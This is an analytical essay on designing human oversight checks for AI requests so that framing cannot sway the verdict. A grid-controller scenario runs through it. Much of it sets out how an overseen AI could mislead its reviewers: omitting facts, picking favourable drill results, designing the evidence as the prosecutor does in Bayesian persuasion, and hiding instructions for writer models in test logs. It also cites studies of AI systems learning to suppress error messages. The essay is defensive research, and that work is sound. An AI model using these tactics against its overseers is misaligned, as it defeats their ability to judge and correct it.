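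In those conversations, unlike in a framing check, the AI could introduce new claims. The most persuasive instruction was to provide facts and evidence, while an instruction to reframe the issue in moral terms did worse than just asking the model to be persuasive. If the facts are fixed in advance, a similar selection method might have less effect.

An AI system could learn a lot about framing effects from routine approvals. A system that sees each verdict alongside the framing that produced it has the same evidence as designers who pool requests to measure those effects. Designers can slow its learning by telling it only the final decision, not which framings the overseers saw. They can't hide the decision, because the system has to know whether it may act.

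## Having other people or models write the framings

A random draw helps only if the presenter hasn't shaped the pool. The simplest way to ensure this is to stop the overseen AI system from writing framings at all. For the grid, the arrangement could work like this:

1. The AI system submits a fact base and supporting records, such as test logs and data from past shortages. It writes nothing that overseers will read.
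2. Separate writers turn the facts into framings. They could be staff, or an AI model that is weaker than the overseen one but better understood.
3. A third party who wrote none of the framings checks that they are equivalent.
4. A random draw decides which overseer sees which framing.

When other people or models write the framings, the AI system can no longer send four loss framings. But the writers could do so instead, so how well the arrangement works depends on how independent they are.

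### What independence requires

Whoever writes the framings should not gain from either verdict. Staff at the company that sells the controller have a reason to write framings that favor approval, and so do staff whose managers want requests cleared quickly. A model's training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks, which could produce a similar slant.

The AI system should also have no way to influence the writers. Otherwise, it might add a note arguing for its request, hide instructions for a model writer in a test log, or resubmit the request until it reaches a sympathetic writer.

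A model's preferences can also spread in a less obvious way, when another model is trained on its paraphrases. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a small OpenAI model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated things, such as software updates. They discarded unfaithful paraphrases and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining ones. This copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The effect was almost as large when the sentences insulted dolphins.

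Only two of the five animals produced a strong effect, and both models were copies of the same model. Still, training a writer on the overseen system's old requests could pass on that system's preferences through text that looks harmless to any reviewer. The experiment doesn't suggest that a writer would pick them up just by reading a submission.

Finally, the writer and the checker should not make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of a writer's framings are slanted. If the checker misses 10% of those, 1% of all framings are slanted and get through. If the checker tends to overlook what the writer overlooked, and so misses half of the slanted framings, the figure rises to 5%.

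### Models that share mistakes and habits

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to this agreement, and about 7 points in a larger set of 349 models. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different makers and designs. Using another company's model to write the framings may therefore reduce shared errors less than designers expect.

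Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. For the same reason, a model checking framings could approve a misleading one written by a related model.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

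Those tests have answer keys, which framings don't, and evidence about wording is more direct. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts, then trained software to recognise each version's rewrites. Software trained on rewrites by a version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of those by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from the same period. Software trained on rewrites by GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company.

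Models of the same generation thus seem to share vocabulary across companies. This doesn't show that they would favour the same verdict, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars using an expert's comments. The students had made small changes in various directions when they revised their own essays using the same comments, whereas all three models moved the essays in a common direction, which the researchers describe as towards support for self-driving cars.

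In one case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar in a student's writing. The student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, and Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

A shared leaning towards automation would matter for the grid request. This is only one topic, though, and the researchers measured movement with embeddings, which respond to style as well as meaning. Designers could test for the problem directly by having the overseen system and each candidate writer describe the same fifty decisions, then comparing how often each starts with the automatic option or describes outcomes as losses.

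### Wording that survives a rewrite

Even a writer with no such habits may copy those of the AI system. If the submission mentions "400 clinics without power", most paraphrases will probably mention clinics without power too.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models summarise interviews and product reviews. About 22% of the summaries changed the source's overall sentiment. The rest preserved it, which readers normally want, but this means a slanted submission will often produce a slanted framing. The summaries also resembled the beginning of the source slightly more than the middle or end, so the AI system might benefit from choosing what comes first in its submission.

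A model that writes the framings may react to slanted wording much as an overseer would. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, reworded 1,000 texts to sound more positive or more negative. The rewording changed eleven models' judgements of the texts' sentiment much as it changed people's.

Designers can prevent most of this by having the AI system fill in a form instead of writing prose. The form would have a fixed order and a separate field for each fact. Every outcome would have fields for both halves, such as the number of clinics with power and the number without. The writers would then have numbers to work from and very little wording to copy. When a request doesn't fit the form, a staff member could reduce it to a list of facts before the writers see it.

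### How faithfully models rewrite

Writers also have to preserve how certain each fact is. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from research findings and radiology reports. Another model, which the team had checked against the judgements of 129 people, compared how certain the original and the paraphrase sounded. The certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the research paraphrases and 24% to 38% of the radiology ones. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In the grid request, "tests suggest a one-third chance" might become "has a one-third chance".

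The changes can accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Prompts designed to prevent this only reduced the problem. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found similar accumulation in long editing jobs, where even the best models tested had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content by the end. Writers should therefore produce each framing directly from the fact base, never by rewording another framing.

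A single rewrite still needs checking, and checkers may disagree. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models were told to rewrite claims without changing their meaning. People judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the originals, but they often disagreed about which ones were not. Their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so one checker's approval is weak evidence that a rewrite kept the original meaning.

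A change of substance can also be mistaken for a change of framing. Hwang and colleagues used language models to write thousands of framings that were supposed to preserve the facts. In one of their examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". An idea can be contested without being harmful, so a person could reasonably want to remove the first post and keep the second.

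*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often 27 systems slanted one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, for instance by assigning blame or stressing one side of a story. Larger models such as GPT-4 often did this more than human writers. Many smaller models did it less, though often because they wrote too poorly to convey any interpretation. Models with extra training on human-written BBC summaries did it less than the same models without that training, which suggests that designers could train the model that writes the framings on carefully vetted ones. By the same measure, the human writers slanted 31% of their summaries about health and science and about 53% of those about politics.

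Most of the models in these studies are smaller or older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may rewrite more faithfully. But designers who wanted a weaker, better-understood model to write the framings would choose a smaller or older one.

### When the writer understands less than the AI system

A weaker writer may not understand the decision well enough to restate it. Suppose the controller's one-third chance of success applies only while a particular transmission line is working. A writer who doesn't see why that matters might mention the line in one framing and leave it out of another.

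Checkers can have the same problem. The judges that Kim and colleagues tested underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked a correct answer as wrong whenever they would have got the question wrong. A weak checker might reject an accurate framing or replace a correct fact with an error.

A writer can also restate every fact accurately without knowing which framing would change the verdict. Someone who understands how clinics cover for one another in an emergency would know to stress that all 600 would lose power at the same time. A writer without that knowledge might produce eight paraphrases that differ only in ways that don't matter to any overseer.

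Writers could ask the AI system to explain a request, but this would give it a way to steer them. It is safer to put questions in writing, keep the answers on file and let an independent expert comment on them. However, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that very capable systems may produce safety research whose arguments people cannot follow, which would make its errors impossible to identify. If a request to an overseer were that hard to follow, these precautions would not be enough, because only the AI system could write accurate framings. Overseers with no more expertise than the writers probably couldn't judge such a request, however well it was worded.

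### Referendum questions, ballot titles and briefings

Public institutions have long taken the wording of a decision away from people who want a particular result. In 2015 the British government introduced a bill for a referendum on leaving the European Union, with the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" and the answers "yes" and "no". The Electoral Commission (2015), an independent body that must report to Parliament on such questions, had a research agency test the question in 5 focus groups, 24 in-depth interviews and 65 shorter ones. It also consulted campaigners, academics and experts in plain language.

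People found the question easy to understand, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only the option to remain and made "yes" the answer for keeping the existing arrangement. The Commission recommended a question that named both options, with the answers "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". The government accepted this.

The Commission had itself suggested the yes/no version in 2013, as one of two options. It reported that the campaigners' views in 2015 added something its earlier assessment lacked. So people with a stake in the result can be useful reviewers, as long as both sides take part.

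Polls that randomly split their samples can measure how many votes a wording would change, which interviews can't. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* describes two such polls, by ICM and ComRes, which compared the yes/no question with wordings close to the Commission's. YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015) reports a different test, which kept the yes/no answers but changed which side "yes" stood for. The table shows the lead for staying in the EU.

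| Poll in 2015 | "Yes" means stay | Alternative wording |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | 18 points | 10 points (both options named) |
| ComRes | 27 points | 18 points (both options named) |
| YouGov | 7 points | 8 points ("yes" means leave) |

These results are compatible. The word "yes" alone may have had little effect, while naming both options made leaving more attractive or made some people less sure. The ICM and ComRes samples were fairly small, but their results were similar. A fall of 8 or 9 points in the lead equals about 4% of people changing sides. Leave won the 2016 referendum by less than 4 points, but the wording may have mattered much less on the ballot, after months of campaigning, than it did in the polls.

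The change also drew criticism. Rentoul, in *Daily catch-up*, pointed out that the Commission had allowed a yes/no question in Scotland's independence referendum. He suspected it of favouring whichever side it expected to lose, so that the losers couldn't complain. In its statement, the Commission said the yes/no question was not significantly leading and stressed how the public would see the result. Designers of an oversight check have less need to satisfy rival campaigns, so they can give more weight to measured changes in verdicts.

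Good wording also can't fix a vague option. According to the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017), witnesses complained that "Leave" covered everything from a clean break to close access to the EU. "Approve the controller" would be just as vague if the fact base didn't specify who could switch the controller off.

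Another risk is that the official who writes the framing also has a stake in the decision, as can happen with ballot titles in the United States. In California, the elected attorney general writes the titles of statewide ballot measures. In 2008, supporters of a ban on same-sex marriage collected signatures under the title "Limit on Marriage". The state's supreme court then recognised a right to same-sex marriage, and the attorney general, Jerry Brown, retitled the measure "Eliminates Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry". Supporters sued, but a judge let the new title stand. The supreme court's ruling gave Brown a factual reason for the change, but voters could easily react differently to the two titles. Judges mostly check whether a title is false or misleading, so they can let an accurate but slanted title stand.

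Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, rely on people from competing sides to keep the wording fair. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing, discusses the subject in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. An advisory group that includes people from the competing sides reviews the briefing beforehand. Participants often change their minds, but this doesn't show whether the briefing was neutral, because the discussions and the experts may also have influenced them. To test the briefing's neutrality, organisers would have to randomly assign participants to different versions.

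For the grid, designers could ask an engineer who supports the controller and one who prefers the manual procedure to review every framing.

### Choosing between staff and models

| Writer | Cost and speed | Expertise | Exposure to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid operator's staff | Expensive and slow | Know the grid well | Managers and colleagues may want a particular verdict |
| Outside staff | Expensive and probably slowest | Have to learn about the grid | Fewer ties, but they may want to please whoever pays them |
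| Model related to the overseen AI | Cheap and fast | Probably closest to the AI's own | Most likely to share its habits |
| Older, unrelated model | Cheap and fast | May misunderstand difficult requests | Probably fewer shared habits, but hidden instructions could steer it |

Suppose the grid system makes 300 requests a year and each needs eight framings. If a person takes 15 minutes to write each framing, all 2,400 will take 600 hours, or roughly a third of a full-time job. That may be practical for a power grid, but not for an AI assistant that asks permission dozens of times a day. A model could write the same framings in minutes, though people would still have to check at least some of them.

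Templates could reduce the work. For each common kind of request, staff would write eight framings with blanks for the numbers, and reviewers from both sides would approve them once. Software would fill in the blanks from the AI system's form, so neither the AI system nor another model would choose any of the words. Someone other than the AI system would have to choose the template and watch for facts that don't fit it. Staff could then spend their time on unusual requests, using a model's drafts where they help.

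## Misleading overseers in ways that no reframing reveals

An AI system that no longer writes the framings can still influence the verdict through the facts it submits. Suppose that once the grid controller starts, staff cannot override it for 48 hours, and the AI system leaves this out. Overseers would reasonably assume that if the controller failed, staff could step in and restore power to 200 clinics by hand. The controller would then seem to offer a one-third chance of keeping all 600 clinics powered and a two-thirds chance of powering the usual 200 after a short interruption. That averages about 333 clinics and hardly ever looks worse than the manual procedure. Most overseers will approve the controller under the gain framing, the loss framing and any other framing that honest writers produce from the same facts.

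### What the check holds fixed

If the choice of facts influences a verdict, it does so under every framing, and comparing the verdicts shows nothing.

Let w be the full situation and B(w) the fact base that somebody draws from it. Every framing f is a text written from B(w), so the verdict depends on w only through B(w). Suppose staff can override the controller at once in situation w₁ but have to wait 48 hours in w₂. If the AI system submits the same facts in both, then B(w₁) = B(w₂). For any given f, the overseer then gives the same verdict in both situations, apart from noise, so adding framings cannot distinguish them.

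*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a similar example. A judge grades solutions by their final answer alone. There are ten possible answers, and each can come from a valid or a flawed solution. No grading rule that uses only the answer can tell valid solutions from flawed ones, however long the rule is, but a second observer who reads the reasoning can. Adding framings is like lengthening the grading rule, so overseers need a second source of facts to learn about the delay.

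### Misleading with true statements

The AI system doesn't have to lie. Every statement in the table below could survive a sentence-by-sentence fact check.

| Method | What the AI system does in the grid case |
|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out the 48-hour delay |
| Selection | Reports three drills in which the controller kept every clinic powered, but not the other nine, most of which failed |
| Misleading true statement | Writes that "staff can override the controller at any time after start-up", when start-up takes 48 hours |
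| Control over the options | Offers only the controller or the manual procedure, although engineers could add an override switch within two weeks |
| Emphasis | Mentions the delay once, among thirty facts that are mostly about savings |

Selection can make weak evidence look strong. If each drill has a one-third chance of success, twelve drills will include at least three successes about 82% of the time. If someone picks three drills in advance, all three will succeed less than 4% of the time. The statement "The controller kept every clinic powered in three drills" is true in both cases, and the overseer can't learn from any rewording of it whether the drills were picked before or after the results were known.

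Rewriting a true but misleading statement may expose the problem, because a careful writer might ask how long start-up takes. That question would reveal the delay without any comparison of verdicts. It is harder to notice when someone controls which options the overseer sees. An overseer can sincerely prefer the controller to the manual procedure under every framing and still prefer to both a controller with an override switch, which was left out.

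Emphasis lies somewhere between framing and content. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) distinguishes two kinds of framing effect. Equivalency framing uses different but logically equivalent words, such as "95% employment" and "5% unemployment". Emphasis framing draws attention to some of the relevant considerations. For example, people's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether a speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety.

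Free speech and public safety are different considerations, so someone who turns against the rally after hearing about safety may have a good reason. Druckman therefore doesn't count that person's preference as dependent on arbitrary wording. By contrast, it would make no sense to say that avoiding 5% unemployment matters more than securing 95% employment, because they are the same outcome.

The order of questions can change the emphasis. In an old survey that Druckman describes, 36% of Americans said they would let Communist reporters work in the United States. The figure was 73% among people first asked whether a Communist country should let American reporters in. The earlier question brought fairness to mind, so Druckman considers this closer to a change in emphasis than to equivalent wording.

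The check can therefore only partly test emphasis. If every framing must contain all thirty facts, designers can move the delay from the end of the request to the beginning and see whether verdicts change. A change would show that position matters, though the new verdict may be the better one because the overseer has now noticed the delay. But if 29 of the thirty facts concern savings, reordering won't remove the slant, because it comes from the choice of facts.

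### Why agreement can add false confidence

A strong enough fact can outweigh the framing and so make verdicts stable. Druckman gave students the disease problem, but for some he replaced the programmes' neutral names with "Democrats' Program" and "Republicans' Program". The table shows how many chose the sure programme.

| Label on the sure programme | Lives saved | Deaths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
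| Neutral | 68% | 24% | 44 points |
| The student's own party | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
| The opposing party | 29% | 18% | 11 points |

When the programmes had neutral names, the majority choice reversed between framings, as usual. With party labels, the majority chose its own party's programme under both framings. Druckman regards a party label as relevant information, so these students weren't necessarily making a mistake. But a presenter could use the same effect to pass the check. If the presenter mentions in the grid request that a respected engineer supports the controller, but leaves out that three others oppose it, the endorsement may make verdicts agree across framings.

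Agreement could then be a slightly bad sign. Suppose that 10% of requests rest on a misleading fact base. Verdicts agree across framings for 70% of the honest requests, many of which involve close trade-offs, and for 95% of the misleading ones, because their facts all point the same way. Among the requests that pass, the misleading share is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 13%

The numbers are invented, and the effect would be the other way round if misleading requests agreed less often than honest ones.

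### Choosing which evidence exists

Overseers could try to correct for slanted facts by remembering that the presenter wants approval. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this may not protect them, even if they reason perfectly.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, cares equally about both errors, and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She therefore convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely (ties again favor the prosecutor). The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the result honestly.

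Without any investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the judge then convicts 60, of whom 30 are innocent.

| | Investigation incriminates | Investigation clears |
|---|---|---|
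| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the investigation incriminates someone, the probability of guilt is 30/60, or exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 defendants out of 100, even though nobody has lied to her or hidden a result, and she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

The investigation doesn't help her. She reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants, the 30 guilty ones she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits. She would also be right 70 times if she ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

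The prosecutor's power does have a limit. If the judge convicts only when guilt has probability t or more, at least a share t of those she convicts must be guilty, so

P(convict) × t ≤ P(guilty)

With t at 50%, she convicts at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of defendants. If she required 90%, she would convict at most 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, slightly more than the 30% who are guilty. A demanding standard of proof therefore protects an overseer better than knowing the presenter's motives, but it also lets the presenter block some correct approvals by choosing weak tests.

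An AI system that picks the tests for its own controller is in the prosecutor's position. It could choose a drill that every safe controller and 3/7 of unsafe ones pass, then report the drill and its result truthfully. Rewording the report would not change how strongly the result supports the controller's safety. In the model of Dütting and colleagues, too, a sender who can't change the wording can still optimise the evidence.

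Real overseers may be worse off than the judge. She knows exactly how the investigation works, and the prosecutor can't discard a result he dislikes. An AI system that could run several drills in private and submit the best one would be selecting which result to report, as well as using a convenient test.

### When silence gives the presenter away

An older result in economics is more encouraging. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may withhold any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever he withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman.

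In the grid example, suppose the override delay could be 1, 12, 24 or 48 hours, all equally likely, and the request doesn't mention it. If overseers took silence to mean the average, about 21 hours, a system with a delay of 1 or 12 hours would do better by disclosing it. Silence would then mean 24 or 48 hours, an average of 36, so a system with a 24-hour delay would disclose too. Only a system with a 48-hour delay has no reason to disclose, so overseers can infer the delay from its silence.

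The prosecutor succeeds where the salesman fails because the prosecutor decides what evidence will exist, whereas the salesman can only hide data he already has. A sceptical overseer can penalise an AI system for hiding a drill result, but can't penalise it for never running a drill unless the overseer knows which drills were possible.

The disclosure result also has demanding conditions. Disclosure must cost nothing, and the buyer must be able to verify what the salesman reports and to detect that he is withholding something. Milgrom notes that this amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". An overseer who has never heard of override delays draws no conclusion when a request doesn't mention one.

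Limited attention weakens the result further. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only k facts, the salesman may report the k most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those k. Limiting a request to ten facts therefore does little good if the AI system chooses the ten.

### Evidence from AI systems

Training can reward an AI system for hiding things from the people who judge it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare samples of an AI's behaviour and training favours the ones they prefer. In one example, an AI assistant installs software while a person sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log shows no error, the person can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never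 attempted that step. A person who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate that log above one with a visible error, so the assistant learns to suppress error messages.

Suspicion can cause the opposite problem. In a second example, the default log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. If the person takes this to mean that the assistant skipped the step, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They call the first problem deceptive inflation, in which an AI does better by making people overestimate its performance. They prove that, under their assumptions, when the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Overseers who follow the sceptical buyer's example may therefore get requests so long that the important facts are hard to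 find.

When the learning algorithm was given an exact model of the person's beliefs, the assistant behaved correctly in three of four simple simulations, though one of those successes was due to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors because the person's feedback was compatible with more than one goal.

There are more realistic cases than these deliberately simple examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand by video. They sometimes believed that the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Describing the same video differently wouldn't have corrected them, though a second camera might have. Lang and Forré also cite research in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to judge answers and computer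 programs.

Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion suggests how much a presenter can gain from choosing which facts to present. They counted the checkable claims that AI models made in 91,000 conversations. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the study's conditions, and for 75% among models that had only their developers' training.

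Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. With the combination of methods they estimated to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

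Yet falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information made its claims slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the study, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. An AI system that submits only true facts may therefore lose little influence.

The evidence linking claims to persuasion is partly correlational, and overseers who judge technical requests may respond differently. Overseers should also be safer from persuasion if they can't talk to the AI system, because conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

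### Finding the facts that the presenter left out

The most direct remedy is to have someone else establish the facts. Investigators could read the controller's manual, choose the drills and ask the engineers which other options they considered. This counters omission and selection while the evidence is being gathered, and the prosecutor no longer gets to design the investigation. It can still fail if the investigators don't think to ask about overrides, or if they rely on logs that the AI system writes.

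Full investigations take a lot of work. Lang and colleagues mention the possibility of combining evaluations based on everything an AI did with less demanding ones based on partial information. If investigators fully examine a random 10% of requests and always recognise a misleading fact base, a system that submits 20 misleading requests has an 88% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). But any single misleading request still has a 90% chance of escaping investigation, which is a serious problem if it is the one about the grid.

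Requiring disclosures takes less work. The AI system could have to fill in a form that asks how many hours must pass before staff can override the controller. If it leaves the field blank, overseers can see that it declined to answer, so they know what it could have disclosed, as the argument about the salesman requires. The form should ask for a number because the system could answer "Can staff override the controller?" with just "yes". It should also ask for the alternatives that the system rejected and for the total number of drills as well as their results.

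A form can cover only the facts its designers anticipated, and someone still has to verify the answers. Penalties for withholding facts may help less than expected. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller who owes damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught increases, plausibly because buyers who expect compensation are less wary when a seller discloses nothing. Overseers receive no such compensation, but they might also become less suspicious if they trusted the rule to produce every important fact.

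An opposing brief gives somebody a reason to look for what the form misses. A person or another AI model argues against the request, and overseers read both sides. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, built a training method on a similar idea. A monitor reads the full record of what an AI agent did and reports any deception. A verifier then scores the report:

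- c points for exposing deception that the record supports
- 0 points for correctly reporting that there was none
- −c points for anything else, including false accusations

The agent loses reward when the monitor exposes its deception. A correct report scores at least c points more than an incorrect one, so honest reporting remains the monitor's best strategy as long as the verifier's average error on any report is below c/2. Li and colleagues prove that the agent then has nothing to gain from deception, provided the penalty is large enough to offset the benefit. In role-playing tests with small language models, their method reduced deception by 26% more than the best alternative. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

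The monitor has an advantage because it can see the full record. An opponent who sees only the AI system's submission is as unlikely as the overseer to discover the 48-hour delay. An opponent who wants a rejection may also leave out the controller's benefits, and if both sides can add facts, the one that adds more may win. Overseers therefore need a way to verify claims from either side and penalize those that fail.

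Designers can also vary the facts themselves. They could tell a panel of people who resemble the overseers that the details are hypothetical, then give separate groups different versions of the grid request. Suppose the results were as follows.

| What the request includes about overrides | Approve the controller |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Staff can override it at once | 82% |
| Staff cannot override it for 48 hours | 30% |

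The first two rows would suggest that people assume the facts are favorable when they aren't told otherwise, and the third would suggest that the delay matters a great deal. With differences this large, about 12 people per version would usually be enough to detect the gap between the first and last rows. A change in verdict between these versions isn't a sign of unreliability, as it would be between equivalent framings, because a sound verdict should change when the relevant facts do.

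The experiment can't establish which version is true, but it can help investigators decide which fact to verify first. Designers can collect facts to test from incident reports, operators of similar equipment and whoever writes the opposing brief. If none of these sources mentions a controller that locks out its staff, nobody will include the delay in the experiment, and the first group's 80% will look like informed support.

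## What to do when the verdicts disagree

Even when the fact base is honest and complete, overseers may approve the grid controller under the loss framing and reject it under the gain framing. The fallback rule then determines which verdict takes effect for the clinics. A presenter who can make the verdicts disagree can therefore get whatever outcome the rule prescribes.

### The tie rule for AI judges

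AI developers already use a rule for handling conflicting verdicts when they compare chatbots. They often ask a language model which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and this judge may favour an answer because of its position. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested three such judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), showing them pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. The researchers therefore asked the judge twice, swapping the order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. If the verdicts conflicted, they recorded a tie.

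They also found that three worked examples raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but warned that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate.

The rule spread quickly. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes how it is used to produce the AI feedback that trains other models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends it. *JudgeLM* (2023) criticized the rule early on as a compromise that doubles the work without making the judge more reliable, and instead trained the judge on examples in both orders.

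Later tests suggest that the rule helps some judges more than others. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared ways of correcting five AI judges. On ordinary chatbot answers, the tie rule raised one judge's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points. Combining the rule with a scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning raised another judge's agreement by 11.5 points. A tie counted as a mistake whenever people had preferred one of the answers, so the rule lowered agreement each time it replaced a correct verdict with a tie.

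Soumik's judges had almost no position bias, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of them strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, and this bias reached 0.76. Swapping the order of the answers can't reveal the formatting bias, because the judge picks the formatted answer both times.

Other judges still depend heavily on position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict when the order changed. It picked whichever answer came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that balancing the order of the possible scores improved agreement with people only when the judge was already strongly biased. *DIAL* (2026) avoids declaring ties by estimating the order effect statistically and correcting the judges with a limited number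 of human comparisons.

A tie does little harm in a ranking of chatbots, because thousands of other comparisons remain. But the grid has to run on either the manual procedure or the controller, so its designers need a rule for choosing one.

### Seven rules applied to the grid

Suppose again that approval of the controller is 28% under the gain framing and 78% under the loss framing. The table shows the result of applying each rule.

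| Fallback rule | Outcome for the grid | Who gains if someone provokes disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the proposal | The manual procedure stays | Anyone who wants the proposal to fail |
| Keep the current arrangement | The manual procedure stays | Anyone who benefits from what is already running |
| Follow the majority of framings | The controller wins if most framings mention losses | Anyone who can influence the mix of framings |
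| Average the verdicts | 53% approve, so the controller narrowly wins | The side that would lose an honest vote |
| Refer to a senior panel | Depends on the panel | Anyone who expects a friendlier panel, or wants a delay |
| Show both framings and ask again | Uncertain | Anyone whose side does better when both appear together |
| Postpone | The manual procedure stays for now | Anyone who gains from waiting |

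Rejecting the proposal is simple and makes sense if a wrong approval would be much worse than a wrong refusal. But it blocks good proposals whenever noise alone makes the verdicts disagree.

Rejecting the request and keeping the current arrangement have the same result here, but the two rules can conflict. If the controller were already running on a trial licence and the AI system asked to renew the licence, rejection would switch the controller off, while keeping the current arrangement would leave it on. One advantage of keeping the current arrangement is that staff know how it behaves. But under that rule, a presenter who has got something running could keep it running by making every review inconclusive.

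Following the majority verdict uses all the verdicts and always gives an answer if the number of framings is odd. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites evidence that a majority vote or an average usually does better than people who choose for themselves among several advisers. That advantage comes largely from independent errors cancelling out. Three loss framings, however, tend to push overseers the same way for the same reason, so the errors add up instead.

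Averaging also takes account of how large each majority was. It works well for AI judges because swapping two answers reverses their positions exactly. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a judge's score is q + b in the original order, where q is its preference for the answer shown first and b is the pull of the first position. After the swap the score is −q + b, so

q = [(q + b) − (−q + b)] / 2

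If the judge calls the first answer "much better" (+2) but declares a tie (0) after the swap, both q and b are 1. This calculation keeps the preference that the tie rule would discard.

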